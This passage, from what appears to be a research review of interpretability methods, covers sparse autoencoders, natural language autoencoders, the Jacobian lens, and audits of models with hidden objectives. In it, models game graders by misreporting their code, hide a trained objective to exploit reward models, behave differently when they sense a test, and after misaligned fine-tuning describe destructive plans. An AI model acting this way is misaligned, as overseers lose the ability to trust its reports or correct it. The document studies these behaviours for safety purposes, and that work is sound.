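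Some latents from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when they were added to a smaller one, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing text that contained the phrase.

Larger SAEs had the opposite problem of combining separate concepts into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can cover them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, so only one has to fire. Training penalizes every active latent, so it favors the nine combinations even though they add no information.

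To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so such combinations don't fully explain what larger SAEs learn. The researchers also didn't test very wide SAEs like the one Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

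### Interpretable latents from random networks

A model that has learned nothing can also yield latents that score as interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the randomized and original models, then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing. The randomized and original models had similar scores in many settings, especially at the largest model size.

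They also tried a control in which a word got new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that latents from an ordinary random network score above chance because a word like "bank" still produces similar activations each time. An SAE can then give the word a latent of its own, and "the word bank" is an easy label to write and to score.

The trained models did differ from the random ones in a way the scores didn't reflect. In later layers of a trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that they learn nothing from it.

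In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The six researchers work at HSE University in Moscow and several other institutes. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third version, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixes when each latent fires.

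The table gives their results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first row is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The second is how accurately a single latent detects a concept such as the topic of a news story, where guessing scores 0.5. The third is how well someone can use latents to edit one fact without changing related ones, for instance by changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

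| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline comes close on every test, since the frozen decoder is the best baseline at detecting concepts and the soft-frozen decoder is the best at editing facts. The appendix includes 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs on each test. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons at reproducing variation, in 21 at detecting concepts and in 20 at editing facts.

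The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that combines 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real concept (0.8² + 0.6² = 1) satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. A purely random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with the concept, and the editing score was still 0.68.

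SAEs still do strikingly well with so much of them fixed at random. Frozen random directions get a detection score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right.

They also ran a test with synthetic activations, which they built from 3,200 chosen directions so that they knew the right answer. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, three of four SAE types reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Real activations may behave differently, but safety researchers have particular reason to worry about missing rare concepts.

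### Latents that fail to fire

The example passages on Neuronpedia show when a latent fires, but not when it should have fired and didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. The first author was a student at The Harker School, a secondary school in California, and the other two were an independent researcher and a researcher at Stanford. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked for ten new passages like them, and counted how many made the latent fire.

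Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94 on this measure, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. However, in one of the million-latent SAEs, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A monitor that relied on such a latent to catch harmful requests would miss most of them, even though the latent's label and examples looked fine.

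To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, annotators compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples. The study probably understates the problem because it excluded latents that activated rarely or needed a lot of context, which made up about four-fifths of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

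One known cause of such failures is absorption. An SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for a particular word, such as "snake". Training favors having fewer latents active, so the S latent can learn not to fire on "snake", an exception that its label doesn't reveal. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S but misses the rest for no apparent reason.

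Absorption is one of eight measures in SAEBench. The team that built it included independent researchers, staff of Decode Research and a researcher at Anthropic. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad concepts in a small inner set of latents and finer ones in larger sets around it, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Google later used this type for Gemma Scope 2, so outside testing seems to have helped a company build a better suite.

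### SAEs against cheaper methods

An SAE with gaps in its list of concepts could still be the best tool available. To find out, researchers have to compare it with a simpler method. If they already know which concept to look for, the usual alternative is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the concept is present. Training a probe takes labelled examples, such as a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.

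Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Linear probes were nearly perfect. Classifiers built on a few SAE latents did clearly worse on the new kinds, and SAEs trained specially on chat data closed only about half the gap. Seven of the eight authors had helped make Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to want their SAEs to do well.

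The team responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It had found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in data sets, but it no longer expected them to transform the field and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Nine months later Google released Gemma Scope 2, presenting it as a way to help safety researchers understand complex behavior in language models. The two decisions are compatible, because a team can stop trying to invent better SAEs and still think that other people should have good ones, especially for exploring a model without knowing what to look for. The suite's transcoders also help researchers trace a computation, which a probe can't do.

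The results of comparisons like this depend heavily on the quality of the simple method. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe one study in which classifiers built on SAEs beat a baseline that used only the last token's activation. In another study, the baseline combined information from every token, and much of the SAEs' apparent advantage went away. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the change in baseline may not fully explain the different results.

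Simple methods have also done well at steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write in a certain way. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. Asking the model in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAEs were not competitive.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result from a 2026 test that tried to control which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. The simple method averages the activations on text in the target language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a version that used SAE latents. They caution that the two versions acted on different layers, so the use of SAEs may not explain the entire gap.

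Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, dispute the AxBench result in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to choose and name the latents, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Part of the earlier poor result therefore probably came from choosing the wrong latents or from misleading labels, rather than from the SAEs themselves.

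But this defence gives up the main attraction of an SAE, which is that it finds concepts without labelled examples. Somebody who has the examples could fine-tune the model or train a probe without training an SAE first. The result is more encouraging for people who already have a free SAE, since they can reuse it for many concepts.

### Who did the checking, and what it cost

A small academic budget could have covered most of these tests. The table estimates the GPU rental for a main part of each study, at the $3 an hour used earlier. Where a paper doesn't give the training time, the estimate comes from the cost formulas. The estimates leave out salaries, failed runs and fees for the language models that wrote and scored labels.

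| Study | Institutions | Largest model | Estimated GPU rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | EleutherAI | 8B | $180 to $340 for the nine Pythia SAEs |
| Leask and colleagues | Durham, Decode Research, Apollo Research and others | 2B | under $10 for the eight GPT-2 SAEs |
| Heap and colleagues | Bristol | 6.9B | $450 for the 6.9B model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | HSE University and others | 8B | $3,900 for 108 SAEs |
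| Tian and colleagues | Harker School, Stanford | 2B | very little, as they used existing SAEs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Decode Research, independents and others | 9B | $600 to $1,200 to run the tests, without training |

These tests are good evidence for community-run interpretability. Researchers didn't need a large cluster to find that SAEs depend on their random seeds, or that the usual scores can be high for a random network. These findings matter more to anyone relying on SAEs than another million latents would. A company could have run the same tests for a tiny fraction of its budget, but outsiders published most of them.

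The work was less independent of companies than the table suggests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote two of the six papers, and three of the six tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google had paid for. DeepMind itself ran the test that changed a company's plans. Anthropic had also published work on sensitivity in July 2024, over a year before Tian and colleagues found a faster way to measure it. Outsiders seem to have mainly added more people with different suspicions, which is roughly what one would expect from Konwinski's argument for wider participation.

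All six studies used models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Their findings may extend to larger SAEs, because sensitivity and the overlap between seeds both fell as width grew. But more training raised the overlap, and companies can afford more training. Only a test on a large company's SAE could settle this.

### Decompositions that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can't run such a test when the model is closed and the developer hasn't released the SAE, with a few partial exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published passages that activate latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so anyone can judge whether a label fits those passages. In May 2024 Anthropic also let the public talk for a day to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, so people could see that the latent had a strong effect.

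Neither exception allows any of the tests above. Published passages show where a latent fires but not where it fails to fire when it should, and the developer chooses which passages to publish. A demonstration of one latent is little evidence about the roughly 12 million others in use. No outside group appears to have published a seed, sensitivity or random-baseline test of a company's decomposition of a closed model. The lack of such tests matters more now that companies cite interpretability findings in the safety documents they release with new models.

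A company could permit several of the tests without releasing the model. To measure sensitivity, an outsider only needs to send in text and get back the strength of a chosen latent. Steering tests require a way to turn latents up and down. For the seed test, company staff could train a second SAE and let an outsider compare the two sets of directions, or at least publish the overlap themselves. A service that reports on a model's internals might help people evade its safeguards, but companies could reduce much of that risk by limiting access to a few vetted researchers and a sample of latents.

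### Whether cheaper methods narrow the gap

If a linear probe detects a known danger better than an SAE, the companies' advantage in computing power matters less. For a model like Kimi K2, one node of eight GPUs running at the speed of Goodfire's harvest would process 10,000 labelled passages of 500 tokens each in about six minutes, for $2.40. Training the probe itself would cost almost nothing, because it has only about 7,000 weights. A million-latent SAE for one layer has 14 billion weights and would cost about $3,400 by the earlier estimate.

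For known dangers, then, computing costs give companies little advantage over universities. But somebody still has to host the model, and a probe needs activations just as an SAE does, so outsiders can't train one on a closed model. Companies also have better examples because they can draw on records of how people actually try to misuse their products, while academic groups usually have to invent examples or use public collections. Prompting needs no access to internals, but it can't show that a model is hiding something.

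Probes also don't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to train them on. SAEs should be most useful here, and spending more on them still helps, since Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones miss. But the tests also give the most reason to doubt SAEs here. A concept that nobody thought to look for will often be rare, and SAEs are least reliable on rare concepts, whoever trains them.

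## Repeating company findings on open models

Outsiders who study open models have to hope that their findings also hold for closed ones. One way to check is to look in open models for something a company found in a closed one. Since March 2025, researchers have done this with Anthropic's circuit tracing, OpenAI's work on "misaligned personas", and two Anthropic methods that turn activations into words.

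### Circuit tracing on small models

In March 2025 Anthropic published ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model, using attribution graphs. Five months later, in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reported the results of attempts to repeat this work on open models. The models were GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, all small even for 2025.

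Some of the findings replicated. When Gemma 2 2B completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas fired first, then latents that promote the word "Austin". Anthropic had found the same intermediate step in Haiku. The graph also showed direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Anthropic had found that Haiku picks a rhyme before it starts writing the line. The small models' rhyming looked cruder. To rhyme with "bent", they seemed to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a few dedicated rhyme latents. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models work this way or whether the transcoder had split one concept into several. They said their findings were often less "exciting" than those on Haiku, and attributed this to the models' size.

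Using a transcoder can also change what researchers find when the model stays the same. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* looked at how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. Academic researchers had already studied this mechanism in 2023 with other methods. Goodfire's transcoder had many narrow latents, including one that fires only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how transcoders are trained.

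Addition has a similar problem. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs. Transcoders are trained to reproduce a layer's output, not to preserve the shape in which the model stores numbers.

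The method therefore reached open models quickly, with a public tool available within three months, but only the simpler findings have clearly been repeated. The software is no longer the main obstacle to trying larger models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could handle any model in the standard Transformers library after a little setup. Someone still has to train the transcoders. In tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than separate transcoders for each layer, but the difference wasn't dramatic, so per-layer transcoders are a reasonable option for groups that lack the resources to train cross-layer ones.

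### Misaligned personas in three models

Early in 2025, researchers outside OpenAI discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI then looked for the cause by comparing the model's SAE latents before and after fine-tuning (Wang et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Several latents that represented unpleasant characters had become more active, and one "toxic persona" latent had the most control over the behaviour.

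Andy Arditi was working on the same question in May 2025 as an Anthropic fellow, and stopped when he learned of OpenAI's work. He later published what he had in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, which made them misaligned on other topics too. He then ran each model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the activations just before the answer began. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction that represents what the fine-tuning changed.

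Arditi ranked the SAE's 131,072 latents by how closely they matched this direction and kept the top 200. To see which affected the model's behaviour, he turned each one up and down while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet containing $500.

One of Llama's latents fired on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character without safeguards, and turning it up made Llama describe plans for mass destruction. Qwen had latents for sarcasm, fictional villains and sadism. OpenAI had found similar latents in GPT-4o, including ones for sarcasm and for prompts that use a character to get around safeguards. When Arditi removed ten latents at one layer of each model, misaligned answers became much less common but didn't disappear.

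This is the best evidence here that a safety finding can carry over from a closed model to open ones. Both projects found villain latents even though their SAEs were quite different. OpenAI's had 2.1 million latents, about 16 times as many as Arditi's, and was trained on 200 times as much data. The villain latents therefore probably reflect the models rather than one particular SAE.

Arditi's results call for caution, though. He chose the ten latents by hand from the top 200, with help from Claude's ratings of how relevant each was to misalignment, and someone looking for misalignment-related latents among 200 may well find some. In Llama, the chosen latents also became more active after fine-tuning on *good* advice, which surprised him. Latents from different models count as "similar" here if they fire on similar text. Nobody can compare the directions themselves, because each model has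 its own activation space.

### Putting activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

```
activation h  →  verbalizer  →  text  →  reconstructor  →  ĥ
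loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

The verbalizer turns the activation into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation.

Without initial training, the verbalizer would write nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers first have Claude write summaries of text snippets and train both copies on pairs of summaries and activations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately.

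The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and NLAs often make things up. One wrongly described a text about Korean history as naming a particular royal chronicle. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour. By the end, the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the activations, up from 38%. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens.

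Anthropic itself applied the method to open models and released the code and several trained NLAs with the paper in May 2026. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a free service for two of these NLAs, on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, so the 10,000-token conversation would take a little over five hours.

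Both of these NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, which may not be the best place to look for a hidden motive. Anthropic tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced text about the grading system, while one at two-thirds depth produced text about particular bad habits but not the motive behind them. So if an outsider uses the released NLAs and finds nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence that nothing is there.

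Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to repeat the finding about rhymes on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the next line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house".

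By July 2026 Neuronpedia also hosted an NLA that Andy Xu had trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but they couldn't reproduce the rhyme planning. The model may be too small to plan rhymes, or its NLA may not be good enough to show the planning. Someone could try the same poem on the 70-billion-parameter Llama for free, which would be a fairer test.

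### Whether a model knows it is being tested

The most important NLA results for safety are about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned that it might be in a test.

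Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Only 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When Claude rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

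Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on Opus 4.6, but they can on Gemma or Llama. Doing so would show whether open models also have unspoken suspicions and whether realistic prompts reduce them, but it wouldn't confirm Anthropic's numbers for Claude. Covering fifty tokens per response takes at least four requests, so the free service could handle about 30 responses an hour.

### The Jacobian lens

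Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation is pushing a model towards, is much cheaper. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to the activation would change the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the answer over 1,000 passages:

```
J       = average of (change in final layer) / (change in activation)
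lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))
```

J and W_U are matrices. The model uses W_U to turn its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and norm rescales the numbers before this step.

The averaging separates a concept from how the model uses it in one passage. Suppose that strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of three passages. In the only passage that asks about legs, it also raises the score for "eight" by 3. The average increase is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

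The lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 treating suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions, although its output didn't mention this. When the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the right moments.

The first outside replication of Anthropic's global workspace paper was finished before the paper came out. Anthropic had invited an outside researcher to review a draft. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes how the reviewer and two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for Qwen3.6-27B from only 25 passages of 128 tokens. A coding agent did this fairly well from the paper alone. They also tried the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where four passages took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $24, and the full 1,000 passages would cost $6,000. Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten passages work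 almost as well, which would cost $60. The team didn't check the larger model's lens very carefully.

Several of Anthropic's experiments worked on Qwen, but one important comparison was less clear. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first compute "France" and then "Paris". If so, replacing "France" with another country in the middle layers should change the answer more effectively than replacing "Paris", because the model hasn't reached "Paris" yet. Sonnet 4.5 fitted this pattern. In Qwen, the two replacements worked about equally well on some of the prompts the reviewer looked at, as we would expect if the model combined general ideas of Frenchness and a capital city instead of taking two steps. Qwen may take two steps less often than Sonnet 4.5, but a few prompts aren't enough to tell.

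The team also found something in Qwen that isn't in Anthropic's paper. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). These appeared in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that might be prose or a song. Suppressing them made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. The reviewer suspects that English-language models have the same concept but no single token for it, so the lens can't show it. The result is preliminary, but it shows that an open model can be better to study than a closed one.

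Volunteers soon made their own versions. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description, without any public code, and ran it on a Mac with models of up to 9 billion parameters. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, used a model with 0.8 billion parameters. For a French sentence about the season after summer, its lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top in the middle layers, where an older method ranked them below 900th. This showed that the tool works on a tiny model, but the tutorial didn't repeat the experiments that change activations, so it didn't show that such a model reasons the way Sonnet 4.5 seems to.

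The reviewer considered the lens about as useful as an SAE, good for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a method that only counts words in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

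### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

| Company finding | Closed model | Open-model attempt | Open model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps in recall, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | By June 2025 | 2B | Held, alongside shortcuts |
| Misaligned personas, June 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2025, published by September | 7B and 8B | Mostly held |
| Planned rhymes read by an NLA, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | By July 2026 | 1.5B | Not reproduced |
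| Two-step recall read by the Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before publication | 27B | Partly held |

Outsiders had each method within about three months, and sometimes before the company had published anything, so delay isn't the main problem. The results get weaker where the open model is very small or the behaviour is more complex, but four pairs are too few to tell which matters more. The closed models also differ from the open ones in their training, so a failed replication could have several causes.

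The tools make comparison even harder, because even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn mostly different latents. If an SAE for Llama lacks a latent that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, the cause may be the SAE rather than a difference between the models. A match is stronger evidence than a mismatch, which is one reason to take Arditi's result seriously.

Similarities are easier to find between models that share a base. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that an NLA trained on one version of a Claude model also seemed to work on other versions fine-tuned from the same base, though they didn't study this carefully. This fits Google's experience adapting its base-model SAEs to chat models. An open model trained separately by another company is much less closely related to a company's model than these versions are to each other.

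Fine-tuning still changes what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the finished assistant and found that only the assistant showed reactions such as concern for safety while it was still reading the user's message. Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, also shapes how a model responds to dangerous requests and to tests, and developers keep much of it secret. Open models are therefore probably better stand-ins for company models in research on recall or grammar than in research on a particular company's safety training. Goodfire's odd results when steering DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also suggest this.

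### What open training data adds

Even a perfect copy of a model's weights doesn't show why the model learned something. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very slight clues, that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

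An outsider could have noticed the Russian answers, but only Anthropic could search the training data. Anyone can search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3. A researcher can find the documents on which a latent fires most strongly, then resume training from an earlier checkpoint without them. If the latent no longer appears, those documents probably caused it.

The search would cost more than most of the experiments in this section. The figure usually given for Olmo 3 7B's training data is about 6 trillion tokens. Running the model over all of them would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations and cost $640,000 at the speed and price assumed earlier. A 1% sample would cost $6,400, and a keyword search could narrow the data first at almost no cost.

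*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an individual's upload, uses Olmo's checkpoints to track the same 32 random directions through training. The uploader got the method wrong four times before getting it right, and every wrong version gave plausible numbers. The uploader could find the mistakes only by comparing the results with a lens that someone else had published. Anyone who replicates a company's work needs a reference like this, and closed models usually don't have one.

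### Borrowed methods and findings nobody can check

Outsiders depend on companies for many of their methods, but this dependence is fairly mild, because a company can't easily take back a method it has published and outsiders can often come up with the same idea themselves. Slava Chalnev invented something very close to the NLA at about the same time as Anthropic. Two other researchers had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Kit Fraser-Taliente was in Anthropic's fellowship programme when he developed his version. Outsiders also test and change the companies' methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* starts training from deliberately wrong descriptions, such as calling a recipe a text about dogs, to see how much the starting descriptions matter. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a modified lens for eight open models.

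The ties between companies and outsiders have become closer, though. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed Anthropic among its supporters.

Findings about a particular closed model are harder to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's output described this as a way to mislead a grader. If that is right, it is a clear case of hidden deception in a leading model. But outsiders can't run an NLA on Mythos Preview, and finding similar behaviour in Gemma would show only that such deception is possible.

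Outsiders can't always check the behaviour through the public interface either. In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a hidden instruction that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions showed that the model had noticed it. The researchers add in an appendix that the result doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, because the behaviour is sensitive to small details of how the model runs. An outsider who tried it would probably have seen something different, and without that appendix couldn't have told whether the original result was wrong.

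## Experiments that vary what auditors can see

Outsiders have trouble checking claims about a closed model's internals, but researchers can measure how much that lack of access matters. They deliberately train a flaw into a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and count how often the auditors find the flaw. These experiments are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether interpretability helps with a safety question.

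### Why black-box access may not be enough

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who gets a harmful answer has shown that a problem exists. Getting none shows much less, because nobody can try every possible input and the model may give harmful answers only to untested ones.

Black-box results can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, since the explanations often don't match how it reached those answers. And when a harmful request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it.

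White-box access could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In practice, a capable model probably does represent the user's politics, because this is so useful for predicting text, and the auditor would then still have to find out whether the model panders.

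Casper and colleagues conceded that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They wanted auditors to use both, because the two kinds find different failures. White-box attacks often produce gibberish that no person would think to type. Auditors can also build an attack on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were built this way, so white-box access to open models already helps outsiders test closed ones.

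*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show what the system does. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong if a model can recognise a test and behave differently, as Opus 4.6 may do.

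### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known contest, which took place at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to act on most of these biases, but held a few back. The model also exploited the held-back biases, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models and not just the specific biases it was trained to act on. Finally, they trained it to resist questions about its goal.

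Four teams, who had not been told about the model's hidden objective, had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could use the weights, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

The winners used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get around the model's concealment. These methods work well together. An auditor who notices chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong can search the training documents for "chocolate" and find one that explains it. An SAE latent that fires on text about reward models can also suggest a search term.

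Black-box methods also revealed some of the model's secret. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At that rate, 20 independent samples would include at least one revealing passage about 91% of the time. An auditor would still need to recognise the clue and have an interface that allowed this kind of prompt.

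The contest is weak evidence about which kind of access matters. It tested only one model, and if exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the interface-only team. Every team had either both the weights and the training data or neither. The SAE wasn't a separate form of access either, because the researchers had trained it on the model's own data, including the made-up documents, so an outsider with only the weights could not have built the same one.

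### An open copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version of the auditing game model that anyone can study, along with its training data. They built it on Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited biases they had held back from this training.

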